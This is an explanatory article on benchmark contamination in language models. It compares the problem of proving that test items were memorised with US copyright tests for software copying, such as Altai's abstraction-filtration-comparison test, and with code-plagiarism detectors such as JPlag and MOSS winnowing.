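# Legal tests for software similarity as tools for detecting benchmark contamination

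## Benchmark contamination and the problem of proving copying

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the items are typically exam questions, mathematics problems or small programming tasks, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. People expect a model that solves 80% of a benchmark's programming tasks to solve roughly 80% of similar tasks in actual work. That prediction fails if the benchmark's tasks and solutions were in the model's training data, the huge body of mostly web text it learns from, because the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out.

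*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares contamination to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key. The marks alone do not show which student had the key. Courts hearing software copyright disputes and universities using detection programs to find copied coursework face a similar problem. Two programs may look alike because one programmer copied the other, or because the task left both little choice.

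### How test items get into training data

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming exercises, has an item that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. Given [1, [2, [3, 4]]], the function should return [1, 2, 3, 4]. The benchmark's own solution keeps a stack of lists to unpack and works through it until it is empty. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a function that does the same job differently in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. This function goes through the list element by element and calls itself whenever an element is a list. A model that had learned it would have little left to work out when given the test item. A text like this, which poses an equivalent problem in different words, is called a semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues found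 at least one for every item in MBPP.

Exact copies also get into training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawls that pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and solution write-ups that repeat the problems, question-and-answer collections used in later rounds of training, and developers who add the items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that deleting the original file from the training data does not help much, because people quickly copy a new benchmark into other repositories, forums and derivative datasets. Sometimes developers include a benchmark by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for one of Olmo 3's last training stages. Outsiders could discover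 this only because the data were public. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

Keeping a benchmark secret blocks just one of the five routes to contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish. If a private medical test is built from published case reports, its answers are already on the web. Another route does not involve training, since a model with internet access may look up the answers during the test. That needs different remedies, such as cutting the connection.

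### Two meanings of contamination

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) made this complaint in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* before proposing their own definition. Older definitions concern whether the training data includes test data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines contamination as overlap between the training set and the test set, or D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅. Taken literally, this covers only exact copies. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training items that have the same meaning as a test item or come from the same distribution, such as the other half of a benchmark split at random.

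That last extension is contentious. Palavalli and colleagues count any leak as contamination if it gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. They consider it legitimate preparation to practise on ordinary training examples for the same kind of task and, in general, to see the test questions without the answers.

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define contamination by its effect, as artificially inflated performance that does not generalise, rather than by the inclusion of test items in the training data. They argue that internet-scale training data contain samples of almost any task, so inclusion has no clear threshold and is little guide to whether a score is reliable. They add that a developer can inflate a score without training on any test item, by building many versions of a model and keeping whichever does best on the benchmark. Their detection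 method therefore compares a model's scores on the original benchmark and on a similar one.

Below, contamination means the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Score inflation means the part of a benchmark score that comes from contamination and would disappear if the model were tested on equivalent unseen items.

A model can be trained on benchmark questions without scoring better on them. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training data of a small language model, some of them 144 times. They then trained the model on fresh text, using five times the amount that a standard rule of thumb prescribes for a model of that size. Afterwards, it did no better on the leaked questions than on questions that were not in its training data. The model was heavily contaminated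 if contamination means that the training data included benchmark questions, but clean if it means that their inclusion raised the model's score.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of MBPP and of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into the training text of four small models. By the end of that training, the models' advantage over uncontaminated twins had shrunk to almost nothing. They then gave the models post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The post-training data contained no test items, yet an advantage of more than two percentage points appeared in nearly every case. A finding that contamination has not inflated a model's score therefore applies to the version tested, and may not hold for the version the developer eventually releases.

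Explaining score inflation requires distinguishing memorisation, a model's stored ability to reproduce or recall specific training material, from generalisation, its success on items of the same kind that were not in its training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) produced something close to pure memorisation. They trained models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the score, but at around a hundred it rose sharply to the maximum. When they reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to that of an uncontaminated model, which was practically zero. The models were tiny and could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination, so they had little mathematical ability from which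 to generalise.

Results from larger models are less clear-cut. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, while the score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat. They call this shallow generalisation. The flat score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was already close to guessing on the detective puzzles before this training.

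### How much a leak adds to a score

A simple mixture formula connects contamination to score inflation. Let f be the share of benchmark items that leaked, p_m the model's accuracy on those items, and p_g the accuracy that it reaches by generalisation on the rest. Then:

observed accuracy = f·p_m + (1 − f)·p_g

Without the leak, the model would have scored p_g throughout. Subtracting p_g leaves the inflation:

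score inflation = f·(p_m − p_g)

Suppose that a tenth of the items leaked (f = 0.1), that the model recalls all of them (p_m = 1.0) and that it can solve 60% of such items unaided (p_g = 0.6). Its observed accuracy is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, four points above its unaided accuracy. With the same leak and recall, a model that can solve 30% unaided gains seven points, and one that can solve 90% gains one. Such leaks therefore inflate weak models' scores most and narrow the measured gaps between models. Unequal recall can offset this, because larger models tend to memorise more.

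Measured accuracy on leaked questions is lower than perfect recall would give. The largest model that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 52.06% of held-out questions, 67.61% of those that had appeared four times in its training data and 95.40% of those that had appeared 144 times. If a tenth of a benchmark had leaked four times over, the formula gives an inflation of 0.1 × (67.61 − 52.06), or about 1.6 points. At 144 repetitions, the inflation is about 4.3 points. If the model forgets the leaked questions, p_m falls back to p_g and the inflation goes to zero, but f does not change.

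An evaluator usually observes only one number, but the formula has three unknowns. A score of 64% is equally consistent with the leak just described and with a model that solves 64% of the items without a leak.

Even when an evaluator knows which items leaked, comparing a model's scores on leaked and unleaked items isolates the effect of the leak only if the two groups are equally difficult. Bordt and colleagues could assume this because they chose the leaked questions themselves, but the assumption often fails outside the laboratory. Spiesberger and colleagues found, for example, that easier programming-contest problems in the CodeForces benchmark were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data. A model would do better on those problems even without the leak, so a simple comparison would overstate the leak's effect.

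The formula also assumes that a leak has no effect on scores for the unleaked items, and the MuSR experiment contradicts that. Scores on the leaked and unleaked halves rose together, so comparing them would show no inflation even though the whole score rose by about 20 points. Whether those points count as inflation depends on which unseen items one accepts as equivalent, because the gain persists on fresh items from the same benchmark but mostly does not carry over to a different benchmark for the same skill.

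### What an evaluator can see

An evaluator can estimate only some of these quantities, depending on what he or she has access to. Cheng and colleagues classify detection methods as white-box, gray-box or black-box by how much information about a model they require, and three practical positions roughly match these categories.

Developers, and anyone who studies a fully open model such as Olmo, can search the training data for test items and so estimate f, but the search does not directly measure p_m or p_g. Many developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values of its parameters, but not the training data. Someone with only the weights can run the model and read off the probability it assigns to each word of a test item. A suspiciously high probability is a sign that the item may have been in the training data. Most users of commercial systems have only the model's answers. They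 can still alter the questions and see whether the score drops, which gives evidence about inflation but does not show what caused it.

### How a copyright plaintiff proves copying

A plaintiff in a US copyright case can compare the two works but did not see the defendant make the second one. In *Woodland v. Hill*, a dispute over photographs, Judge Lee (2025) of the federal appeals court that covers California wrote that the plaintiff must prove two separate things besides owning a valid copyright. The first is copying in fact, which means that the defendant actually derived one work from the other, whether or not that was unlawful. The second is unlawful appropriation, which means that the defendant took enough of what copyright protects, namely the author's particular expression and not the ideas behind it.

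Independent creation is a complete defence to copyright infringement, so a defendant who produced the same work without drawing on the earlier one has not infringed, however close the match. It is not a defence in patent law, because a patent, unlike a copyright, gives its owner a monopoly.

Direct evidence of copying is rare, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share similarities that suggest copying. To prove access, they must show either a plausible chain of events linking the work to the defendant or that the work had circulated widely. Rodney Woodland, an artist and model, could show neither when he alleged that the musician Lil Nas X had copied twelve of his Instagram posts, each of which had drawn between 8 and 75 likes. Both men used Instagram, as did more than a billion other people, and the court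 found only a bare possibility that the musician had seen the pictures. Judge Lee wrote that availability "should not be confused with access." The law professor Goldman writes in *Photos in a Similar Style Aren’t Copyright-Infringing* that courts have been consistent on this point.

The same court explained in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020) that similarity at this stage must rule out coincidence, independent creation and a common earlier source. Any shared feature may serve as evidence, including features that copyright does not protect. Unprotected material is excluded only at the second stage, which concerns whether the defendant took too much. The case was about the song "Stairway to Heaven" and an older piece called "Taurus". The guitarist Jimmy Page admitted to owning an album with "Taurus" on it, and the jury found that the band had had access to the piece. The claim failed because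 the jury also found that the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar to the later song.

The judges abolished their "inverse ratio rule", under which a plaintiff with strong proof of access needed to show less similarity.

### Where the two problems meet

An evaluator with a suspicious answer faces much the same problem of proof. Publication of a benchmark before the model's training shows availability, and an actual copy in the training data shows access. Similarity between the model's answer and the benchmark's solution may indicate recall, or it may have an innocent explanation. Most solutions to the list-flattening exercise will check whether an element is itself a list, so finding that check in a model's answer is almost no evidence of where the answer came from. An odd variable name or an unnecessary step shared with the benchmark's solution would be much stronger evidence.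 A common source is also possible, since the benchmark's author and the writer of some web page may have taken the exercise from the same textbook. The equivalent of independent creation is generalisation, in which the model arrives at the right program without drawing on the test item.

The evaluator has less reason than the court to ignore the strength of the evidence for access. Proof that an item was in the training data makes recall a more likely explanation for a suspicious answer. But that proof cannot replace the suspicious answer, because a model can forget questions it was trained on, as the experiment by Bordt and colleagues shows.

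At the second stage, a court asks whether the defendant took protected expression, whereas an evaluator asks whether recall raised the score, regardless of who owns the test item. If a model recalls an item that it would have solved anyway, there is copying in fact, but the score is no higher as a result.

US courts handle unavoidable similarities between computer programs with the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, which dates from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) and removes standard or unprotected elements before comparing what remains. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022) describes it as the courts' primary tool in software copyright cases. No published detector seems to apply the whole test to benchmark contamination. The closest method is *CopyJudge* (2025), which applies the test to AI-generated images. One set of models breaks an image into elements and discards those that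 copyright does not cover, and several others then debate how similar the remainder is to an existing work. Some contamination detection methods use parts of the procedure. Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, first collect the training texts that most resemble a test item and then discard those that share only its topic.

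## How courts compare two computer programs

The abstraction-filtration-comparison test comes from *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The first version of the disputed program contained code that a programmer had taken from a competitor. Other programmers who had not seen the original code then replaced it, and the judges had to decide whether the new version was still too similar to the competitor's program.

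### ADAPTER and the two versions of OSCAR

Computer Associates sold CA-SCHEDULER, a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframe computers. Each computer ran one of three operating systems, and software written for one would generally not work on another. Computer Associates therefore put everything that depended on the operating system into a component called ADAPTER. The scheduling part sent its requests for the operating system to ADAPTER, which translated them into a form that the system recognised. This let customers change operating systems and keep their scheduler.

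Altai sold a rival scheduler, ZEKE, which originally worked on only one of the three systems. In late 1983 Altai decided to write a version for a second system. James Williams, an Altai employee who later became its president, recruited his friend Claude Arney, a Computer Associates programmer who knew ADAPTER well. Arney arrived in January 1984 with copies of ADAPTER's source code, the text that programmers write and edit. He had broken his agreements with Computer Associates by taking the copies. He convinced Williams that ZEKE needed a component like ADAPTER but did not tell him where the idea came from. Arney finished the component, which Altai named OSCAR, in about four months. Roughly 30% of its code came from ADAPTER.

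The trial court accepted that nobody else at Altai knew about the copying until Computer Associates sued in 1988. Williams then asked Arney which sections he had copied, but never looked at the ADAPTER code himself. On lawyers' advice, he organised a rewrite. Altai locked away Arney's copy of the code, kept Arney out of the project and gave the work to eight programmers who had not helped develop OSCAR. They worked from a description of ZEKE's operating system services. They replaced the copied sections in about six months, and Altai started shipping the result, OSCAR 3.5, to new customers. Customers who had bought OSCAR 3.4 received the new version free.

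Altai admitted that OSCAR 3.4 infringed and dropped its appeal against an award of $364,444. The trial judge, George Pratt, found that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe, and the Second Circuit agreed. The new version contained none of ADAPTER's code, but Computer Associates argued that it kept ADAPTER's structure, meaning how the program was divided into modules, how those modules exchanged information and what they requested from the operating system. The appeals judges accepted that copyright can cover a program's structure, just as it can cover more of a novel than the exact wording. They then had to decide how much of that structure it covers.

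### Why the court rejected the Whelan rule

Protected expression is hard to separate from unprotected ideas in works that serve a practical purpose. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court considered a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included blank ledger forms. It held that a competitor could publish nearly identical forms, because people needed them to use the system. The Second Circuit inferred from *Baker* that copyright does not protect parts of a program that are necessarily incidental to its function, but the case offers little help in deciding which parts those are.

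Another appeals court had proposed an answer in *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a dispute over dental laboratory software. Under the *Whelan* rule, a program's idea is its overall purpose, and everything not necessary to that purpose is expression, including the programmers' choice among several ways to achieve it. The court described the program's purpose as the efficient management of a dental laboratory. Programmers can write software for that purpose in many ways, so the rule made almost every design decision eligible for protection.

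The Second Circuit objected that a program has more than one idea. A bookkeeping program may contain a subroutine, a smaller program within it, that updates the list of unpaid accounts. This subroutine has its own purpose, and there may be very few sensible ways to achieve it. Under *Whelan*, those few ways would all count as expression, because a company can keep its books without that particular subroutine. The judges also thought the *Whelan* court had misunderstood how programs work. It had used "structure", "sequence" and "organization" interchangeably, although the arrangement of a program's text can differ from the order in which a computer carries out its instructions.

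Computer Associates warned that companies would invest less in software if they could not protect its structure. The judges conceded that the company had a point, but replied that copyright does not reward effort as such. The Supreme Court had said so a year earlier in *Feist v. Rural*, when it refused to protect the names and numbers in a telephone directory. The judges also cited a scholar's complaint that *Whelan* let the first company in a market "lock up" basic programming techniques. They wrote that the limits of protection for program structure remained unclear and that copyright was not ideally suited to software.

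### Abstraction

The test's first step builds on a 1930 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a stage play. Hand observed that one can describe a play at many levels of generality, from the full text to a bare statement of its subject, and that beyond some point the description is too general for the playwright to own. He did not think anyone could say exactly where that point lies.

To apply this to software, a court starts with the plaintiff's code and works up to the program's purpose, reversing the designer's steps. Pratt used five levels: object code, source code, parameter lists, services required and general outline. Object code is the binary version of the program that the computer runs. A parameter list specifies the information a subroutine receives and returns, such as a customer number and a range of dates.

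In *Gates Rubber v. Bando* (1993), the Tenth Circuit, an appeals court based in Denver, proposed a more detailed scheme. Digital Law Online's *Abstraction, Filtration, Comparison*, a chapter of a treatise by the computer scientist Lee Hollaar, reproduces its six levels. In the bookkeeping example they might look like this:

| Level | Bookkeeping example |
|---|---|
| Main purpose | Keeping a company's accounts |
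| Structure or architecture | How the parts for invoices, payments and reports fit together |
| Modules | The part that updates the list of unpaid accounts |
| Algorithms and data structures | The steps for matching payments to invoices, and the format in which the program stores an invoice |
| Source code | The instructions as the programmer wrote them |
| Object code | The binary version that the computer runs |

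The Tenth Circuit did not require courts to use these levels. It expected courts to adapt them to each program with the help of experts, and it treated abstraction only as preparation for filtration.

The choice of level can nevertheless change the outcome. Digital Law Online gives the example of a call to an operating system, an instruction that requests a service such as opening a file. Programmers must write the call in a prescribed form, so two programs may contain the same call without infringement. But at the level of the program's overall organisation, the selection and arrangement of many such calls may be the expression the court is looking for, and someone who examined only individual calls would miss it.

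### Filtration

Once the court has laid out these levels, it removes the elements that copyright does not protect. Some are unprotected because of merger, which applies when there is essentially only one way to express an idea. Protecting that expression would in effect give its owner the idea. The Second Circuit extended this reasoning to efficiency. A programmer could in theory write a subroutine in countless ways, but perhaps only one or two are efficient enough to be practical. A court must therefore decide whether a given set of modules is necessary to carry out its part of the program efficiently, and disregard the modules if so.

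The judges drew support from an earlier case in which a trial court had refused to protect the L-shaped arrangement of the basic spreadsheet screen, or the use of a particular key to open the menu, because most spreadsheets have both. This standard is looser than strict necessity, since designers could have built a spreadsheet that looked different, though few would have.

Other elements are scènes à faire, which are standard or unavoidable in works of a given kind. The doctrine comes from literature and drama. In a dispute over works about the Hindenburg airship disaster, the Second Circuit had refused to treat beer halls, Nazi greetings and German songs as anyone's property, since a story set in Nazi Germany could hardly do without them. In software, the judges wrote, factors outside the program have a similar effect on what programmers write. They listed five:

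- the mechanical specifications of the computer on which the program will run
- compatibility with other programs that it must work with
- computer manufacturers' design standards
- the demands of the industry that the program serves
- programming practices that are widely accepted in the computer industry

In an earlier case about teleprompter software, for instance, a court had refused to protect four modules because any prompting program would contain them. Another had attributed many similarities between two programs for cotton traders to how the cotton market worked.

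The Second Circuit also told courts to remove public-domain material, including code that programmers had shared through freely accessible exchanges. An author does not gain ownership of such material by putting it in a copyrighted program. *Gates Rubber* added filters for processes and facts. Processes can appear at almost any level of a program, for instance as an algorithm or as part of the architecture, while facts usually appear in data structures or in the code itself.

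These filters require different kinds of evidence. A defendant can show that a routine was in the public domain by producing the earlier program. Showing that efficiency left the programmer no real choice requires an expert to say what other programmers could reasonably have written, and experts may disagree.

### Comparison

The court then compares what is left with the defendant's program to determine whether the defendant copied any of this protected core and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole. Copying a small amount of code may therefore be enough if the plaintiff's program depends on it.

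Pratt had filtered the defendant's program, but the Second Circuit told future courts to filter the plaintiff's. Otherwise a court would waste time on features that have no counterpart in the plaintiff's program, and it might overlook a small but vital theft in a large infringing program. This difference did not change the result for OSCAR 3.5, because Pratt had found essentially nothing in it that copyright protected.

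His findings covered each kind of similarity that Computer Associates had alleged, including similar macros, which are single instructions that set off a longer series of operations:

| Element | Finding about OSCAR 3.5 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Virtually no lines identical to ADAPTER's | No similarity |
| Parameter lists and macros | Only a few resembled protected elements of ADAPTER. The others were in the public domain or followed from what the program had to do | Too small a part of the program to support a finding of infringement |
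| Services | The two lists of services overlapped because both programs had to work with the same kinds of software | Filtered out as the result of external factors |
| Organisation charts | Similar, but simple and obvious to anyone who had seen the programs in operation | Given no weight, as scènes à faire |

Pratt closely read the conflicting evidence on the parameter lists and macros. Even viewing it in the way most favourable to Computer Associates, he was not persuaded that the lists and macros were substantially similar.

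Computer Associates objected to the treatment of the charts, arguing that copyright can protect obvious expression. The Second Circuit replied that Pratt had used "obvious" in a narrower sense, to mean features that follow naturally from a program's subject rather than from its author's creativity.

### Infringement without a finding on copying

These findings do not show whether the eight programmers drew on ADAPTER. Pratt assumed that Altai had access to the ADAPTER code when it created OSCAR 3.5, and the appeals judges did the same. They could assume this because it did not affect the outcome. Copyright did not protect the list of services, so Altai would not have infringed even if the programmers had taken it straight from ADAPTER.

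The Second Circuit wrote that filtration, strictly speaking, serves the purpose of "defining the scope of plaintiff's copyright". The test thus concerns unlawful appropriation, not copying in fact, so a defendant who copied can still pass it. The court acknowledged in its conclusion that it might seem counter-intuitive for a company to profit from material that someone obtained illicitly and face few consequences. The judges considered this neither unfair nor unfortunate, provided that the material was free for others to use.

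Computer Associates had also accused Altai of misusing trade secrets, which can include ideas and processes that copyright does not cover. The judges first upheld the dismissal of that claim, but after a rehearing they returned it to the trial court. They reasoned that OSCAR 3.5 might embody many secrets Arney had brought with him even if it contained none of ADAPTER's protected expression.

The rules on expert witnesses reflect the same division between copying and unlawful appropriation. Under the Second Circuit's older case law, experts could compare the two works in their entirety to help establish that a defendant had copied. Ordinary observers then judged, without expert help, whether the copying was unlawful. In *Altai*, the judges allowed experts to help with this second question in software cases, because laypeople cannot easily read code.

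In its discussion of merger, however, the Second Circuit gave a second reason for disregarding efficient structures, and this one does concern whether copying occurred. Programmers aim for efficiency, so several may arrive at the same design independently. The judges wrote that when two programs share an efficient structure, this may suggest independent creation as readily as copying. Such a similarity is poor evidence of copying and should be left out of the comparison.

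One can express the argument as a ratio:

P(match | copied) / P(match | created independently)

If only one design works, someone who copied and someone who worked independently will both almost certainly use it, so a match is no evidence of copying. If there are two equally popular designs, someone who copied will have the plaintiff's design, while an independent programmer will choose it half the time, so a match doubles the odds that the defendant copied. That is weak evidence, but ten such matches would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if the ten choices were independent. They rarely are, because one design decision tends to constrain the next, so the true figure would be lower. Still, someone who discards each weak similarity separately may lose evidence that is strong when combined.

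That loss does no harm when a court is deciding how far a copyright extends, but it matters a good deal when the question is whether one text came from another. The court's argument about evidence also does not apply to every filter. For example, courts must disregard a long, eccentric public-domain routine that appears in both programs, even though the two programs are then almost certainly connected, perhaps only through a common source.

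### Disagreements over how to apply the test

According to Digital Law Online, most US appeals courts have adopted the abstraction-filtration-comparison (AFC) test for cases that do not involve exact copies. Hollaar warns in that site's *Applying The AFC Test* that careless abstraction can leave a court with hundreds or thousands of elements to compare. He adds that most disputes do not need the test, because most infringers copy or distribute a whole program verbatim.

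Hollaar also criticises the order of the steps. Copyright does not protect facts, but it can protect an original selection or arrangement of them. A court that filters out all the facts first can no longer see whether their selection was original, and may conclude that two programs have little in common when they shared that selection. Hollaar suggests that courts may need to look at the overall similarity before they break the programs into parts.

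In 1998 Hollaar and four other computer scientists tried to make the test more workable. One of them was Randall Davis of MIT, whom Pratt had appointed as the court's expert in *Altai*. They submitted a brief to the Second Circuit in *Harbor Software v. Applied Systems*, a case that the parties settled before the judges ruled. Digital Law Online quotes the procedure that they recommended:

1. The plaintiff's expert examines the defendant's code and then describes, at several levels of abstraction, the part of the plaintiff's program that the defendant allegedly copied.
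2. The defendant's expert checks these descriptions for errors and omissions, with access to the plaintiff's entire program.
3. The court filters the plaintiff's material without looking at the defendant's code. If nothing protectable remains, the case ends.
4. The plaintiff identifies the exact lines of the defendant's program that it considers copied, even if the alleged copying concerns only structure.
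5. The defendant's expert prepares matching descriptions of the defendant's program, and a neutral expert may help to resolve disagreements.
6. The court compares the two sets of descriptions.

The third step spares a defendant the cost of a full comparison if the plaintiff has nothing to protect, and it lets the court decide what is protectable without being influenced by what matches. The scientists also asked that the descriptions at each level be complete, and that each component refer either to a more detailed description or to actual code, so that neither side could make two programs look alike by describing them vaguely.

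The first step is more troublesome because a plaintiff who sees the defendant's code before describing its own can look for matches and then present those parts as central to its program. The scientists called this "mining". They accepted the risk because a plaintiff without such access might have to describe its whole program, at enormous cost, to be sure of covering whatever the defendant had copied. They also believed that filtration would expose manufactured claims. Filtration does remove matches that are commonplace or unavoidable, but two large programs will also share some arbitrary choices by chance, and a plaintiff who searches long enough will find them.

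Abstraction involves many judgement calls. The scientists expected the parties to dispute them, so they wanted each side to describe its own code and give technical reasons for its choices. In the *Harbor* case, the trial court had apparently let the plaintiff describe both programs, subject to the defendant's objections.

The brief also mentions a software developer who became suspicious when a competitor's program misbehaved in the same way as his own, a similarity that the task could not explain.

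Jon O. Newman, one of the judges who received the brief, commented favourably on it in a 1999 law review article. He wanted to go further and drop some of copyright's literary vocabulary. He argued that judges who call source code the "expression" of an "idea" tend to apply rules from cases about plays and novels, although a program has no characters and its sequence of steps is not a plot. He preferred the terms "source code" and "program purposes".

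Newman did not find it very helpful when experts only told him whether code was protectable. He wanted them to explain whether programmers could write the source code for the program's essential function in many different ways or in very few. Many ways would strengthen the case for protection, and he regarded this as the merger question in plainer terms. Collecting programs that different people have written for the same task could partly answer that question, although neither he nor the *Altai* judges proposed doing so.

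None of this settled which side must separate protected elements from unprotected ones when the parties disagree, the question that decided *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2023). SAS Institute makes statistical software with its own programming language, and World Programming, a British company, sells a cheaper product that runs programs written in that language. SAS Institute accused World Programming of copying non-literal elements of the software, including the formats for entering commands and the designs of the results. The trial judge in Texas held a hearing on what copyright protected before allowing any comparison. World Programming offered evidence that many of the elements were unprotected, for instance because they came from an early version of the software that was in the public domain. The judge then required SAS Institute to show which elements remained protected. SAS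 Institute instead pointed to the many creative choices that had been open to its designers, and the judge dismissed the copyright claims.

The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. SAS Institute argued that because its copyrights were registered, and therefore presumed valid, the defendant, World Programming, should do the filtering. The majority held that World Programming had produced enough evidence to oblige SAS Institute to respond. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, objecting that the ruling departed from established protection for computer programs. Filtering a large program takes so much work that the party responsible for it may lose by failing to do it. SAS Institute's claims failed before anyone had measured how similar the two products were.

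### The Copilot ruling

A more recent case, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), involved code written by an AI system. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim about Copilot, a coding assistant trained on publicly available code hosted on GitHub. Several programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost verbatim but leaves out the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms. They brought one claim under a 1998 statute that forbids removing or altering such information and two for breach of contract, but none for copyright infringement. The appeal concerned only the statutory claim.

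The judges held that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. They declined to consider a separate argument about the system's input because the plaintiffs had forfeited it. The dismissal was based on the plaintiffs' allegations and the meaning of the statute, so the judges did not need to compare code or apply the abstraction-filtration-comparison test.

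CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the defendants, notes that under the ruling, similarities between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the copyright information. But plaintiffs need facts that point to removal, and a missing notice on similar code is not enough.

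## How code-plagiarism detectors measure similarity

A court usually has two programs to compare, and the parties pay experts to read them. An instructor who sets one exercise for 200 students has 19,900 pairs, far too many to read. Universities therefore use software that ranks the pairs by similarity and highlights matching passages. Alex Aiken, a computer scientist, developed MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity) in 1994. JPlag comes from the University of Karlsruhe and Dolos from Ghent University. All three reduce each program to a simplified sequence of symbols, then search for stretches that two programs share.

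### Tokenisation

Early detectors computed a set of summary measurements for each program and flagged programs whose measurements were close. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002), in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, explain that this worked poorly because whole-program totals discard too much structure. Their tool, JPlag, keeps the structure by converting each program into a sequence of tokens, which are labels for types of program element.

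Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Same Same But Different*, give a small example, a function that takes the square root of each whole number below n, adds one and prints the result. The detector replaces each token with a number:

| Code | Tokens | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `printRoots(int n) {` | method start, variable | 1, 2 |
| `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {` | loop start, variable, assign | 3, 2, 4 |
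| `double d = sqrt(i);` | variable, apply | 2, 5 |
| `d++;` | assign | 4 |
| `println(d);` | apply | 5 |
| `}` | loop end | 6 |
| `}` | method end | 7 |

The function becomes the sequence 1 2 3 2 4 2 5 4 5 6 7. If a student copies it, renames every variable, adds comments and changes the indentation, the copy will produce the same sequence.

JPlag's developers chose tokens for features that a plagiarist would find hard to change. The tokens also record some of the code's meaning. For example, an opening brace at the start of a method becomes "begin method", so it cannot match the brace that opens a loop. This reduces chance matches.

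Tokenisation resembles the abstraction step in *Altai*, except that the detector describes every program at one fixed level, somewhere between the source code and the algorithm. It also discards names for a different reason than a court would. An odd variable name shared by two programs is strong evidence of copying, and the detector ignores it only because a plagiarist can change it in seconds. A person who later reads both files can still notice the name.

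### Winnowing in MOSS

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, characters or tokens. Researchers who study plagiarism detection usually write k for the length and call these runs k-grams. Two programs that share a long passage also share every k-gram in it, so a detector can look for copying by comparing k-grams. Storing every k-gram of every program would take more space than the programs themselves. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the method that MOSS uses to store only a small selection and still find every match above a certain length.

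The first step turns each k-gram into a number called a hash. Equal k-grams always get the same hash, and a good hash function almost never gives the same number to different ones. One common method treats the k tokens c₁ to c_k as the digits of a number in some base b:

H(c₁…c_k) = c₁·b^(k−1) + c₂·b^(k−2) + … + c_k

The next hash follows from the one before it. The program subtracts the leading digit, shifts the rest by one place and adds the new digit:

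H(c₂…c_(k+1)) = (H(c₁…c_k) − c₁·b^(k−1))·b + c_(k+1)

With k = 3 and b = 10, the first three tokens of the square-root function have the hash 123, and the next hash is (123 − 100)·10 + 2 = 232. The full list of hashes is 123, 232, 324, 242, 425, 254, 545, 456, 567. Real detectors use the same arithmetic with far larger numbers.

The second step slides a window of w consecutive hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost of them if there is a tie. With w = 4, there are six windows:

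| Window | Smallest hash |
|---|---|
| 123, 232, 324, 242 | 123 |
| 232, 324, 242, 425 | 232 |
| 324, 242, 425, 254 | 242 |
| 242, 425, 254, 545 | 242 |
| 425, 254, 545, 456 | 254 |
| 254, 545, 456, 567 | 254 |

The selected hashes, 123, 232, 242 and 254, form the fingerprint that represents the function in the search. Neighbouring windows often have the same minimum, so the fingerprint is much smaller than the full list. If the hashes behave like random numbers, winnowing with windows of w hashes keeps a share of 2/(w + 1). In a test on 500,000 web pages with windows of 100 hashes, Schleimer and colleagues computed 1.94 billion hashes and kept 38.5 million, or about 2%. They also proved that any method that chooses one hash from each window using only that window's contents must keep a share of at least 1.5/(w + 1).

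Suppose a second student copies the function, renames everything and declares one extra variable before the loop. The sequence is now 1 2 2 3 2 4 2 5 4 5 6 7, and its fingerprint is 122, 223, 232, 242, 254. Three of these hashes also appear in the original's fingerprint. The simpler rule of keeping every fourth hash would have found no match. The extra token moves everything after it by one place, so that rule would select 123, 425 and 567 from the original but 122, 242 and 456 from the copy.

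Winnowing always detects a shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens, which is six in this example. A run of that length contains w consecutive k-grams, enough to fill one window. The choice of hash depends only on the window's contents, so winnowing selects the same hash from both programs. It may miss shorter runs, and it ignores runs of fewer than k tokens.

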